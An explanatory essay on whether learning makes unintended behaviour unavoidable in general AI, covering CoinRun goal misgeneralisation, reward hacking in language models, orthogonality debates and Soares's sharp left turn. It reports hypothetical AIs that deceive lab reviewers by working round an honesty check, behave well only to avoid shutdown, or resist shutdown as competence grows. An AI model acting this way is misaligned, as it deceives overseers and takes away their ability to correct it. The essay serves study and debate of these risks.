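# Is Unintended Behaviour an Unavoidable By-product of Learning in Generally Intelligent Systems?

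## The question and the ideas it rests on

Machine-learning systems learn their behaviour from examples and rewards instead of having it programmed line by line. Their makers cannot test them in every situation, and in untested ones a system may do things its makers did not want. Researchers disagree about whether learning makes such unintended behaviour unavoidable in a generally intelligent system. Much of the disagreement is about what a system has learned when it can do a task, and a 2021 experiment with a simple video game shows how hard that can be to tell.

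The game, CoinRun, comes from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and must pass fixed and moving obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. The level ends if the character hits an obstacle or 1,000 steps pass. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin. A program can generate any number of levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a few of them.

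In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million time steps. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. For the test, they put it in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

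Two further checks showed what the network had learned to respond to instead of the coin. Part of the network, called the critic, estimates how much reward is still to come. Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, its estimate was much higher near the end than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no significant difference. The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right, although the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. So the critic had learned to link reward with the end wall, while the part of the network that chooses actions had learned to move right.

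The coin may have had a small influence, since the agent missed it somewhat less often than a policy that could not see coins. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* on 50,000 test levels, their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a crude policy of moving and jumping rightwards at random. They attributed the difference to better avoidance of obstacles, and observed the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

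### What training settles and what it leaves open

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. In CoinRun, the network takes the pixels of the screen as input and outputs a probability for each possible move. The parameters start out random. The training algorithm lets the network play, compares the reward that followed each move with the critic's estimate, and shifts the parameters slightly so that moves that did better than the estimate become more likely. After millions of these steps, the network plays well. The algorithm receives rewards but no statement of the goal, and in the training levels "fetch the coin" and "run to the right" earn the same rewards.

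*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the general case with two settings of the parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, which give functions that both score well on the training data but differ on the test data. Because the training score doesn't distinguish them, which one the system learns depends partly on chance, such as the random starting values, and partly on the learner's inductive bias, which is its built-in preference among solutions that fit the data equally well. One such bias is a complexity penalty, a preference for simpler solutions. Generalisation is what a trained system does on inputs it did not see in training. Even new CoinRun levels with the coin at the end require some generalisation. Moving the coin adds a distribution shift, a change between the situations of training and those the system meets later, and the two solutions behave differently only under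 that shift. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines this problem as "goal-environment ambiguity".

Inductive biases are measurable, though they do not always carry over from one set-up to another. In a maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour outweighed shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape, then recorded their choices between unfamiliar pairs of objects in 276 test environments. Shape tended to outweigh colour in these tests. Both teams used convolutional networks, a standard design for images, so the preference presumably depends on the particular objects and training details.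 The choices Brown and Young recorded were still far from random, although nothing in the training had required them to be consistent. They gave each object a single score per agent, and these scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the pairs held back for checking.

A few training levels that distinguish the intended goal from a wrong one can be enough to steer an agent towards the intended goal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably in the test. But a few such levels are not guaranteed to be enough, as *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves. Suppose returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, pursuing the wrong goal lowers the return in a share α of training levels, and training can stop at any policy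 whose average return is within ε of the best. A policy that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. If α ≤ ε, training may accept it. If such levels make up a share β of those met after training, and pursuing the wrong goal can lose more than C on each, the policy's average loss there can exceed βC. With α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, a policy within 0.01 of the best average return in training could fall short by more than 0.45 afterwards. How often training accepts such a policy depends on inductive bias, which the proof does not cover.

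Language models can fail in the same way. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained several models on four-option mathematics questions whose right answer was always option A, then tested them with the options shuffled. The accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B, which has eight billion parameters, fell from 0.82 to 0.31, not far above the 0.25 expected from guessing, and its rate of choosing A rose from 0.26 to 0.94. Larger Qwen2.5 models kept most of their accuracy under the same training. The three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model could still solve some of the problems in its written reasoning but then chose the wrong option. An automated judge found this pattern in about 66% of test items, while a stricter check, which looked for the correct number in the reasoning, found it in 19%.

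### Plain errors, added exceptions and wrong goals

Unintended behaviour is anything a system does that its designers did not want, and it helps to separate three kinds. One is plain error, which is a failure of competence. In an example from Shah and colleagues, an agent in a simulated three-dimensional world had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers turned its visual input upside down, the agent got stuck near the edge of the map and did nothing coherent.

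An agent can learn the wrong goal and still act competently. When paired with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the same agent skilfully avoided every obstacle while following the partner from penalty to penalty. It scored far worse than it would have by moving randomly. Its input included the penalties, so it had the information it needed to change course. Researchers call this phenomenon goal misgeneralisation, and CoinRun is another example. Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to a system when its behaviour amounts to doing some task well. They make no claim that the system has desires or that a goal is represented inside the network.

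The remaining kind, the added exception, has the form "behave as intended, except when X". For example, a CoinRun agent might fetch the coin wherever it lies, except in levels with a purple sky, where it jumps into the lava. If no training level has a purple sky, training cannot rule this agent out. But this agent needs everything the intended agent needs, plus a way to detect purple skies and a routine for jumping into the lava. The wrong goal "run to the right" needs nothing extra and doesn't even require recognising coins, and Langosco and colleagues suggest that it was easier to learn. Any argument that learning discards unnecessary machinery therefore applies differently to exceptions than to wrong goals.

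Some unintended behaviour looks like an exception but follows from the goal the system always pursues. Shah and colleagues imagine two very capable systems that behave identically in training. One does the task as its designers intended. The other pursues a different goal and behaves well because bad behaviour would get it shut down. An observer would describe the second system as well-behaved except when it can escape correction, but a single wrong goal would produce both its good and its bad behaviour.

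Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes a similar distinction. He reserves "misaligned" for unintended behaviour that arises from problems with a system's objectives. If a system built to make money on the stock market loses it through a mistaken forecast, the loss is unintended, but the behaviour is not misaligned if the system was trying to make money. Misaligned behaviour is unintended but competent. Carlsmith compares it to a heat-seeking missile pursuing the wrong target, and a plain failure to a nuclear plant melting down. His term therefore covers wrong goals but not plain errors, and whether it covers an added exception depends on whether the odd behaviour serves an objective. Carlsmith concedes that he has no rigorous method for tracing behaviour to objectives, and that "intended" is vague, since designers may have had no intentions about, say, a robot's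 response to an asteroid impact.

### What "generally intelligent" means

Definitions of general intelligence in machines often focus on breadth. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose AI" for systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) also requires a system to apply domain-general skills such as reasoning, memory and planning, and to reach human level or better on a wide range of tasks. The source of this competence matters most for the question here. A generally intelligent system copes with new situations because it has learned principles that it can reuse, whereas a less general one retrieves stored answers. For example, someone who has learned to add can work out a sum they have never seen, which someone who has only memorised a table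 of sums cannot do.

By this standard the CoinRun agent is general only within its tiny world, but its failure depended on the reusable skills it had there. One precondition that Langosco and colleagues list for a wrong goal is training varied enough to produce robust skills. An agent that has only memorised a route simply fails when its starting point moves, whereas one that can navigate from anywhere may reliably reach the wrong place. Ngo and colleagues add that improvement may make matters worse when a system plans with a model of the world and a separate, biased estimate of what is worth achieving, because a better model makes it plan more competently towards the wrong end. The free-safeguards argument starts from the same reuse of principles but reaches the opposite conclusion, that general intelligence limits its own unintended behaviour.

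### Three readings of "necessary by-product"

The claim that unintended behaviour is a necessary by-product of learning may mean only that some error always remains, which is hard to deny. Training covers a finite number of situations, and the no-free-lunch theorem is, roughly, that no learner does better than another on unseen cases when results are averaged over every way those cases could turn out. Shah and colleagues discuss this theorem as an objection to their own proposals. Carlsmith also grants that one can always construct circumstances in which a system makes a mistake or is deceived.

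A stronger reading is that the same learned principles produce both intended and unintended behaviour, so neither can be removed alone. This combines two claims, that the behaviours share a source (the shared-source premise) and that they are inseparable, and the evidence so far differs for each. The CoinRun agent ran past the coin using the same running and jumping skills that would have taken it to the coin, which fits a shared source. But new agents trained with the coin's position varied in a few levels used those skills to go towards the coin, so the unintended behaviour could be prevented, though this did not test removing it from a trained agent. Mishra and colleagues did attempt removal, with mixed results, by giving their biased models 200 more training steps with shuffled answer options. The mismatch between reasoning and answer almost disappeared in the three-billion-parameter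 Qwen2.5 model, but two of the runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter version still chose A on roughly 84% of questions from unrelated subjects, in a test of only 50 questions.

Even if some error always remains, it does not follow that dangerous behaviour is unavoidable, which is the most alarming reading of the question, because a proof that errors remain does not establish which ones. Plain errors can be disastrous, while wrong goals can have limited effects. Carlsmith describes a power-grid controller whose faulty objectives lead it to cut off one town during certain storms, which is harmful but does not threaten humanity's future. A shared source of unintended behaviour would not make danger unavoidable either, since the behaviour it produces might be mild. Shah and colleagues answer the no-free-lunch objection along these lines. The failures they fear most involve a system whose internal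 workings register that its behaviour is unwanted. Developers could search for that, though a system might also learn to deceive the search.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training against an adversary can rule out wrong goals that substantially reduce return, even if some error always remains. The adversary keeps choosing the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. If the agent ignores its target, the adversary chooses levels where the target has moved. Any policy that comes within ε of the optimum under this training stays within ε of the best return under every distribution shift inside the specified set of levels. The guarantee assumes that developers can train on the levels that expose a wrong goal and can reward the right behaviour in them. Practical versions of the method still produced wrong goals in some of the experiments, though less often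 with more advanced methods.

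## The case that general intelligence brings its own safeguards

Adversarial training of that kind protects a system only in situations that its developers can specify in advance. According to the free-safeguards argument, a generally intelligent system needs less protection in the remaining situations, because the principles that make it competent also limit what it will do there. The argument has no single founding text. People have defended parts of it, sometimes for other purposes, and this version is a reconstruction:

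1. A generally intelligent system is competent because it has learned principles that it can reuse.
2. The same principles produce whatever it does in situations that nobody tested.
3. Hostile or bizarre behaviour would need a source of its own, which training for the intended behaviour did not supply.
4. So the better the principles a system has learned, the less unintended behaviour it will show.

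Someone who has learned to add needs no separate rule against absurd answers, because the correct method doesn't produce them. Similarly, a household robot that has learned what people want from a tidy kitchen should leave a sleeping cat alone, even if no cat appeared in its training. If it threw the cat out with the rubbish, it must have learned something cruder than what people want.

The most contentious premise is that hostile behaviour needs its own source. This is plausible for added exceptions if a complexity penalty makes training leave out the extra machinery they need. It is much less plausible for wrong goals like the CoinRun agent's, which need no extra machinery. To rule out wrong goals too, defenders of the argument must add that a truly general system understands what its designers want and acts on that understanding.

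### Could a superior mind misread an instruction?

Loosemore defends something close to this addition in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. He criticises stories in which a machine does terrible things while following a benevolent instruction. In one, from Gary Marcus, a computer built to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. In another, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a machine that learned to recognise smiling faces from pictures fills the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Loosemore thinks such a machine could not exist, because it would have to be clever enough to be unstoppable and yet believe that benevolence might mean forcing people into something violently against their will. Bill Hibbard had already made a similar objection to the smiley-face story, arguing that a machine able to control the galaxy could presumably tell a tiny drawing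 from a human face.

Loosemore's fuller argument concerns what he calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", the assumption that a machine would treat its own conclusions as beyond question. He argues that an intelligent machine would know that many of its concepts have vague boundaries, that new information can overturn its beliefs, that its probability estimates can be wrong, and that limited resources force it to cut its reasoning short. When the programmers tell it that the dopamine plan results from a design error, they give it strong evidence of the kind of mistake it knows it can make. If it carries on with the plan, it is acting as though it were infallible even though it knows it isn't.

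Loosemore then questions how such a machine could have become intelligent. If it ignores overwhelming evidence that the dopamine plan is a mistake, it presumably ignored similar evidence throughout its development, and so would not have learned enough to threaten anyone. This part of his essay comes closest to the free-safeguards argument. The ability to correct itself in the light of evidence makes a machine formidable, and on Loosemore's view the same ability would correct its misreadings.

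Loosemore ties the argument to how a machine is built. He thinks the frightening stories assume a logical reasoner with an explicit goal statement and a function that scores every possible state of the world. In his alternative, "swarm relaxation", many simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy large numbers of weak constraints. Motivation would work in the same way as thought, so no single badly worded goal could dominate. Loosemore notes that this design has more in common with connectionist systems, the family that includes neural networks, than with logical ones. He counts about seven billion human beings as working general intelligences of this kind, and finds no working examples of the logical kind. Humans support his case less than he suggests, though, since some people understand others very well and harm them anyway.

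### Understanding without caring

The main objection is that a system can understand what people want without being motivated by it. A reader replying to Loosemore imagined programmers who try to write benevolence into code and end up with a formula, B001, that differs from what they meant. A superintelligent machine given this formula might well notice the difference, but it would have no reason to switch to the one its programmers should have written, because its goal is to maximise B001.

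The example exposes a gap in the argument from fallibility. A machine that knows its reasoning is fallible has reason to check whether a plan will really maximise B001. But the programmers' protests are only evidence that they dislike the plan, which the machine may never have doubted. Loosemore replied that his essay is about the mismatch between the code and the ordinary meaning of "benevolence", and that his critic had merely restated the position under attack. But his argument works only if the machine counts this mismatch as an error by its own standards, and he doesn't show that it would.

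Writers on AI risk often illustrate the objection with a genie that understands a wish perfectly but does not care what the wisher meant. One could wish for the genie to do what one means, but programmers would have to build that aim into a machine before it was intelligent enough to interpret it. A later, more intelligent version could work out what they should have written, but they need to know this before that version exists. Krakovna (2015), in *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, adds a comparison with human beings, who understand the "goals" of the evolutionary process that produced them but do not adopt those goals. For instance, people eat sugar for pleasure.

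The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the objection in general form as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent at almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version and concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. For example, an agent that wants to be much less efficient will not stay intelligent for long, and an agent that needs twenty years to consult its goal cannot function. He argues that, apart from such cases, highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal.

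Armstrong argues that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. If some goal G were incompatible with it, a human society that badly wanted to design an efficient system with goal G would be bound to fail, even with a million years and huge resources. That seems hard to believe. Armstrong also points to AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that no real computer could run, which works with whatever reward signal it is given. And he observes that human goals already range from those of saints to those of serial killers, so anyone able to build a human-level AI could probably give it any goal that some human has had.

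These arguments establish what is possible but not what training is likely to produce. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* says the thesis is about the space of possible designs, which contains both AIs that make paperclips and AIs that are nice. Armstrong says the thesis's relevance for designers is mainly limited to a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals. The warning was useful because, as a commenter on *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment* recalls, a surprising number of people once believed a smarter AI would necessarily be good unless someone deliberately programmed it otherwise.

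*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises people for moving from the claim that unfriendly AI is possible to the claim that it is likely, or even that intelligence and motivation are unrelated. In an informal poll on what the orthogonality thesis implies, 14 of 16 respondents chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship, or only an extremely weak one. In a second poll, worded differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny and, as the essay warns, some people may have misread the first question. The confusion still matters, because Armstrong's argument refutes the claim that intelligence guarantees good behaviour but has little force against the weaker claim that the methods people actually use tend to produce the two together. The essay lists ways this might happen. For example, a system might be unable to model social behaviour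 well without acquiring some real sense of social responsibility.

### Skills and goals from one training process

The weaker claim is easier to defend by looking at how developers give a system its goals. In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel distinguishes Bostrom's thesis from what he calls the process orthogonality thesis, the claim that giving a system capabilities and giving it goals are independent processes. If they were, developers might build an enormously capable mind first and then have to insert a goal correctly at the first attempt. He offers several counterexamples, including the thermostat and OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the video game Dota 2. The mechanism that makes a thermostat able to control the temperature also makes it do so, so no one has to add the goal later. OpenAI Five likewise became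 skilful by learning to win.

Some of his other examples are less convincing. He includes Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, but one questioner pointed out that most of the progress behind it came from general advances in computing, and that the function for evaluating positions was added afterwards. The human brain is also a doubtful example. Psychopaths seem to lack some ordinary human values without any obvious loss in their ability to get what they want, which suggests that values and abilities can vary independently even in a brain that learned both.

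In *Orthogonality is expensive*, Beren Millidge explains why intelligence and goals tend to become entangled in neural networks. He grants that one could build an intelligent system with any goal, but asks whether a single system can switch between arbitrary goals while it is running. It could if it had three separate parts: a model of the world that predicts the consequences of actions, a reward function that ranks those consequences, and a planner that searches for the best action. One could then replace the reward function without changing the other two.

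This flexibility takes a lot of computation, because the system has to plan afresh at every step and keep information that is useless for its present goal in case it is useful for another. Developers therefore often train a network to produce good actions directly, without a planner. Such a network takes less computation to run, but what it has learned depends on the reward it was trained with, and its policy for one reward may be very bad for another. Millidge concludes that full separation is one extreme of a trade-off and that we should not expect it by default.

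This weakens the picture of a perfectly capable mind with an arbitrary goal attached, but it doesn't show that the goal entangled with the skills will be the intended one. The CoinRun agent learned its skills and its goal in one process, and the goal was wrong. A reader of Millidge's essay argued that if agents easily learn goals similar to those in their training and struggle to learn others, an agent trained to chat will be easy to teach friendly conversation and hard to teach to seek power, while the reverse will be true of an agent trained on games of power. By that reasoning, alignment (giving agents aims that match what people want) should become harder as developers move from chat to agents that pursue long-term objectives.

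### Human values as a natural abstraction

A better reason to expect a system to learn the intended goal would be that any capable learner could easily represent it. John Wentworth explores this possibility in *Alignment By Default* (2020), and is careful about how likely it is. He begins with a model that simulates every molecule in a group of people. The model could predict everything they do, and in that sense it contains all there is to know about their values, but nobody could point to the part of it that represents those values. The same holds for trees in a molecular model of a forest. Accurate prediction is therefore not enough to give a model an identifiable representation of human values.

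Neural networks trained to predict represent trees in a simple way, for instance through the activity of one neuron or a pattern across a few. Wentworth thinks this is because "tree" is a natural abstraction, a concept that summarises the information about an object that matters far away from it. The presence of a tree makes a predictable difference to a distant observer, but the exact position of a molecule in its bark does not. A real system cannot keep track of every molecule, so it needs such summaries to predict well. He suggests that "human" is also a natural abstraction, and that people have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns. He estimates a chance of about 70% that a broad class of predictive systems ends up with a simple representation of human values.

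Getting a system to act on that representation is a separate problem. Wentworth imagines a second stage in which developers train the system on data about what people want. Such data is always a proxy. Human ratings, for example, reflect what raters approve of, even when they are mistaken about what is good for them. A system that modelled the rating process exactly would learn to please raters. But if the data is noisy enough, it may be easier for the system to use the model of human values it already has, and it would then aim at what the ratings were meant to measure.

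This works only if the data is good enough to pick out human values but too poor to reveal the details of how people collected it. Wentworth says it may be impossible to meet both conditions. Even if the system has a simple representation of human values, he gives only a 10–20% chance that training would make the system act on it. Multiplying the two estimates gives 7–14%, and he settles on about a 10% chance that the whole path works in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. He thinks the most likely failure is that training optimises the system to look as if it is doing what people want.

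These are one person's guesses from 2020, before chat assistants were in wide use, and the 70% rests on an analogy between values and branching patterns that others may not accept. The gap between them still matters, because the argument that general intelligence brings its own safeguards requires a capable system both to contain a usable representation of human values and to act on it, and Wentworth is far more confident of the first than the second.

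### How far training closes the gap

Developers of language models reverse the order assumed in the genie story, where programmers write down a goal first and the machine acquires its understanding afterwards. They first train a network to predict text, which gives it a detailed model of what people mean, and then adjust its behaviour with examples and ratings. By then the network already has some concept of being helpful, so training can strengthen that concept and nobody has to define helpfulness in code. The resulting system can describe what people intend, and it also carries out many instructions as they intend them. Krakovna's comparison with evolution is weaker for such a system, because humans had their motives long before anyone understood natural selection.

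Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argue that AI may be easy to control. They stress that developers can adjust every parameter of a network, which no parent or animal trainer can do with a brain. They also reject the counting argument, which infers from the large number of possible bad goals that training will probably produce one. The immediate effect of training a network to act in a certain way in one situation is to make it more likely to act similarly in similar situations. But the network may respond to a different similarity from the one its developers intended. The CoinRun agent acted similarly in similar levels, but it was responding to the wall at the end rather than the coin.

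Millidge has gone further and suggested that alignment generalises better than capabilities, meaning that good aims should carry over to new situations more easily than skills do. One reason to think so is that judging an outcome usually takes less skill than bringing it about. People who could never build a bridge can see that one has fallen down. A system might therefore be able to recognise what people would want well beyond the point where its own plans stop working. But recognising a bad outcome is a form of understanding, and the genie objection applies however much a system understands.

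*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* takes the opposite view. It accepts that a bias towards simplicity helps "acting smart" carry over to new situations, but not that it helps "acting aligned" as much. It does not see confusion about what supervisors want as the main obstacle. An asymmetry in the feedback would explain the difference. When a system holds a false belief about the world, its predictions fail and training corrects it. When it learns to please raters instead of to serve them, the ratings reinforce the mistake wherever the raters are wrong.

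Recent experiments give some support to the idea that training data shapes a model's motivation, but less to the idea that intelligence brings good motivation automatically. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents discussing a "Model Spec", a statement of how a model should behave. This stage came after the general training on text and before the fine-tuning that teaches desired conduct. It substantially reduced harmful behaviour by models acting as agents. Two models that received identical fine-tuning could also come to hold different values, depending on which spec the earlier documents had discussed, so the examples of good conduct used in fine-tuning did not alone determine the models' values.

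The influence of such documents can also be narrow. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compared a model trained on documents about aligned AI with one trained on documents about misaligned AI. The two models scored differently on tests that resembled the documents, but the gap closed as the tests became less similar, and their scores were not substantially different in more realistic chat and agent tests. OpenAI calls these early negative results and leaves open the possibility that other versions of the method might generalize better. The findings do not directly conflict with those of Li and colleagues, who fine-tuned their models after training them on documents and studied how the documents changed the effects of fine-tuning.

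The reply to the genie objection therefore succeeds in part. It removes the assumption that a system's goal and its understanding must come from different sources, and so removes the need to define human values in code before the system can understand them. But it does not show that training selects the intended motivation from among those that fit the data. It also weakens the premise that training supplies no source for hostile behaviour, because a network that predicts human writing well has to model the flattery, fraud and revenge described there as well as the kindness. Good behaviour then depends on which of these learned patterns later training makes dominant.

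### What the argument predicts

If the argument is sound, a system's good behaviour should extend about as far as its competence. Suppose that testers put a system in 100 situations unlike any in its training and it does something unwanted in 20 of them. Nearly all of the 20 should be plain errors, which a more capable successor should make less often. Few should be competent failures, in which the system skilfully pursues a wrong goal. If wrong goals are common instead, improvement will remove the plain errors and leave the competent failures in place, or turn some plain errors into competent failures. Testers have to record whether each failure was competent, because the total error rate cannot distinguish between these two possibilities. CoinRun is a clear case of competent failure, but a defender can say that an agent confined to one video game never had the general principles that the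 argument requires, so the prediction needs testing on increasingly general systems.

The argument also implies that if the same principles produce good behaviour and competence, a change that destroys the good behaviour should damage the competence too. Jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training, offer a rough test. Jailbroken models don't become useless, so at least some safeguards can fail while the skills remain. A defender might reply that refusing harmful requests is a superficial behaviour that developers add late, and that the argument concerns the deeper principles by which a model understands a task. That reply is fair, but it means the argument doesn't cover the safeguards that developers most visibly rely on.

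If general intelligence brings its own safeguards, training that improves a system's skills should preserve or improve its good behaviour, provided that the training data contains nothing harmful. *Selective Generalization* (2025) reports a consistent trade-off between capabilities and alignment when models receive further training, and finds that mixing in examples of aligned behaviour is not enough to prevent it. This is some evidence against the argument, but some of the cases that motivated the work involve data that is plausibly a source of bad behaviour, such as documents about reward hacking (scoring well on a measure without doing the task). A cleaner test would be to improve a model's skills with harmless data and check whether unwanted behaviour appears elsewhere.

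Finally, when hostile behaviour does appear, investigators should be able to trace it to a specific source, such as bad examples or a reward for cheating, and removing that source should remove the behaviour. The most direct evidence against the argument would be hostile behaviour that arose from ordinary training on the intended task, with no such source.

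## The case that unintended behaviour cannot be avoided

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, has described how ordinary training could lead to hostile behaviour with no separate source. His starting point is close to the shared-source premise, because in his account a capable system misbehaves using the same general skills that make it useful. In the free-safeguards argument those skills are a protection, but Soares thinks they make some unintended behaviour very hard to remove.

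### Deception built from useful skills

Developers might try to make a system honest by penalising deception in training until the system halts any line of reasoning that seems to lead towards it. Soares thinks this could work on a simple system but fail on a capable one, a problem he calls deep deceptiveness. He argues that training can't pick out deception as a single habit. If misleading its operators would help a system achieve its aims, that is a fact about the world, and a general problem-solver is good at finding and exploiting such facts.

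He illustrates this with an invented story, which he admits is unlikely in its details. An AI is designing a bacterium with a diamond-like shell, and it sends instructions for experiments to a laboratory where people carry them out. Training has given the AI an internal check that blocks reasoning about how to deceive anyone. The story then goes like this:

1. The AI prepares an unusually long batch of instructions and looks for anything that might go wrong. It uses a method that has recently worked well, which is to simplify a plan and look for flaws in the simple version.
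2. It finds that long instructions have led to disproportionately long delays, and infers a chance of more than 1% that this batch will block the laboratory for 200 years. In reality, the delays occur because the operators read long instructions and decide whether to reject them. The AI doesn't know about the rejections, because its developers kept those cases out of its training and memory.
3. It tries to work out which instructions cause delays. The evidence points towards the operators, so the internal check blocks the reasoning.
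4. A monitoring process registers that the work has stalled and treats this as an ordinary fault. It translates the problem into an abstract format, a network of points and weighted links with a target state, which the AI also uses for strategy games.
5. The internal check has never had to recognise deception in this format. A search of the network finds a solution, which is to wait for a particular weekday and send a dozen or so small requests first.

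The AI has now found a way to get its instructions past human reviewers, although no single step was deceptive. In the last part of the story, the monitoring process translates the solution back into the original terms and finds that no knowledge was missing. The process concludes that the AI's reasoning fails on certain topics and sets out to fix this, which would mean disabling the check.

Developers could train the AI to avoid obvious deception with little loss of usefulness, since it rarely needs to deceive anyone to do its tasks. But training it to stop looking at problems from new angles would make it much less useful. Developers also might get no warning even if training is gradual, because each skill could develop slowly on harmless problems, and the first deceptive combination could appear only once all the skills involved worked well. Soares therefore regards success in making an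 early system honest as weak evidence that later ones will be honest.

In the story, however, the AI applies all its ability to the experiments and none to being honest. One commenter argued that the check was therefore bound to fail, and that an AI with an equally strong aim of dealing openly with its operators would use the same skills to search its own plans for anything that might mislead them. Another reader suggested having the system reject any plan to get round its own check, but conceded that a more capable system might still come across a misleading plan that the check failed to recognise, even if it had never looked for one.

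The story therefore shows that a general problem-solver can defeat a prohibition that conflicts with its aims. Predicting that it will do so requires the further assumption that training produces such a conflict instead of an honest aim. Soares himself thinks the problem has solutions in principle. Developers could build a system whose aims would not benefit from deception, or understand its reasoning well enough to prevent the dangerous combinations. His argument supports the reading that intended and unintended behaviour share a source and are inseparable, but only for systems that deception would help, so it doesn't show that danger is unavoidable.

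### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares predicts that some system will eventually begin to work well in areas far outside its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. He calls this change the sharp left turn, and expects safeguards to fail at that point because the system's good behaviour will not carry over to these areas along with its abilities.

Soares argues that many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and act effectively. A system can learn them from almost any varied training, much as people can learn arithmetic by counting apples or pebbles. He compares general competence to a well that systems slide into from many starting points. But this competence can serve almost any aim, and he sees no equally strong pull towards the aim that developers want. Nearly every aim also gives a system a reason to avoid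 being shut down, so growing competence works against any training to accept shutdown.

Soares imagines a company that trains AI systems in many simulated environments. The systems follow instructions in English, let certain characters remove them from a game, and answer moral questions well, so the company decides that alignment is easy. Then one system makes the sharp left turn. It had been trained not to convince itself that bad outcomes are unlikely, and this training continues to work because accurate beliefs are useful for any aim. But its training to accept shutdown fails, because shutdown would prevent it from achieving its aim.

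This argument has a different structure from deep deceptiveness. Its premise is that competence rests on deep, general principles, while the good behaviour seen in training rests on shallow ones. If so, the intended behaviour and the later unintended behaviour don't fully share a source, and the free-safeguards argument would fail because developers had been mistaken about where the good behaviour came from.

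Soares's main analogy is with human evolution, which Krakovna used to separate understanding a goal from adopting it. Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness, roughly an organism's success in passing on copies of its genes, directly or through relatives. Humans can now reason about fitness, but they kept the desires for food and sex that once served it, and they invented condoms to have sex without reproducing. Their abilities also grew far beyond those of other animals, and with machines they now fly faster and higher than any bird. Soares predicts that an AI's abilities will leap ahead in the same way while its good behaviour fails to keep up.

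The prediction is hard to test in advance. Soares does not count a language model's good answers to moral questions as evidence against it, because he expects systems to do well on such measures before the turn. He accepts that this is inconvenient and that people who doubt him now may keep doubting him until it is too late. He says a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so could systems passing certain thresholds of ability, which he does not specify, without the turn occurring.

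### How far the comparison with evolution holds

Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that human capabilities jumped for a reason that does not apply to AI. In most species, he says, each generation learns a great deal but passes on only small genetic changes. Human culture changed this by letting people also pass on some of what they had learned.

A rough calculation shows how much difference this could make. If a brain makes two learning updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survived in the culture, culture would still advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. Pope concludes that an enormous amount of learning had been lost between generations, and that human abilities grew rapidly when culture began to preserve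 some of it.

AI developers do not waste learning in this way. They put most of their computing power into training one large network directly, instead of selecting among millions of small learners and deleting each one. To repeat what evolution did, they would have to create a separate learner whose training objective did not include human values, give it about a billion times as much optimisation as the process that created it used, and let it run without supervision. Pope therefore considers evolution a poor guide to the risks of AI training.

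He also rejects the claim that contraception shows a goal failing to generalise. The CoinRun agent was a single network that met new levels after training. Modern humans, however, learn from birth in a different environment from their ancestors, so comparing the two groups means comparing two training runs. We can therefore learn little from their different behaviour about how one trained network will respond to new inputs.

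*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that a historical case can still be useful evidence when we understand the mechanism behind it. Nobody applies so strict a standard to other comparisons, most of which would fail it. Some other animals also pass on learned behaviour, so culture might explain the human leap only in combination with something else, such as a greater capacity to build on what others have learned.

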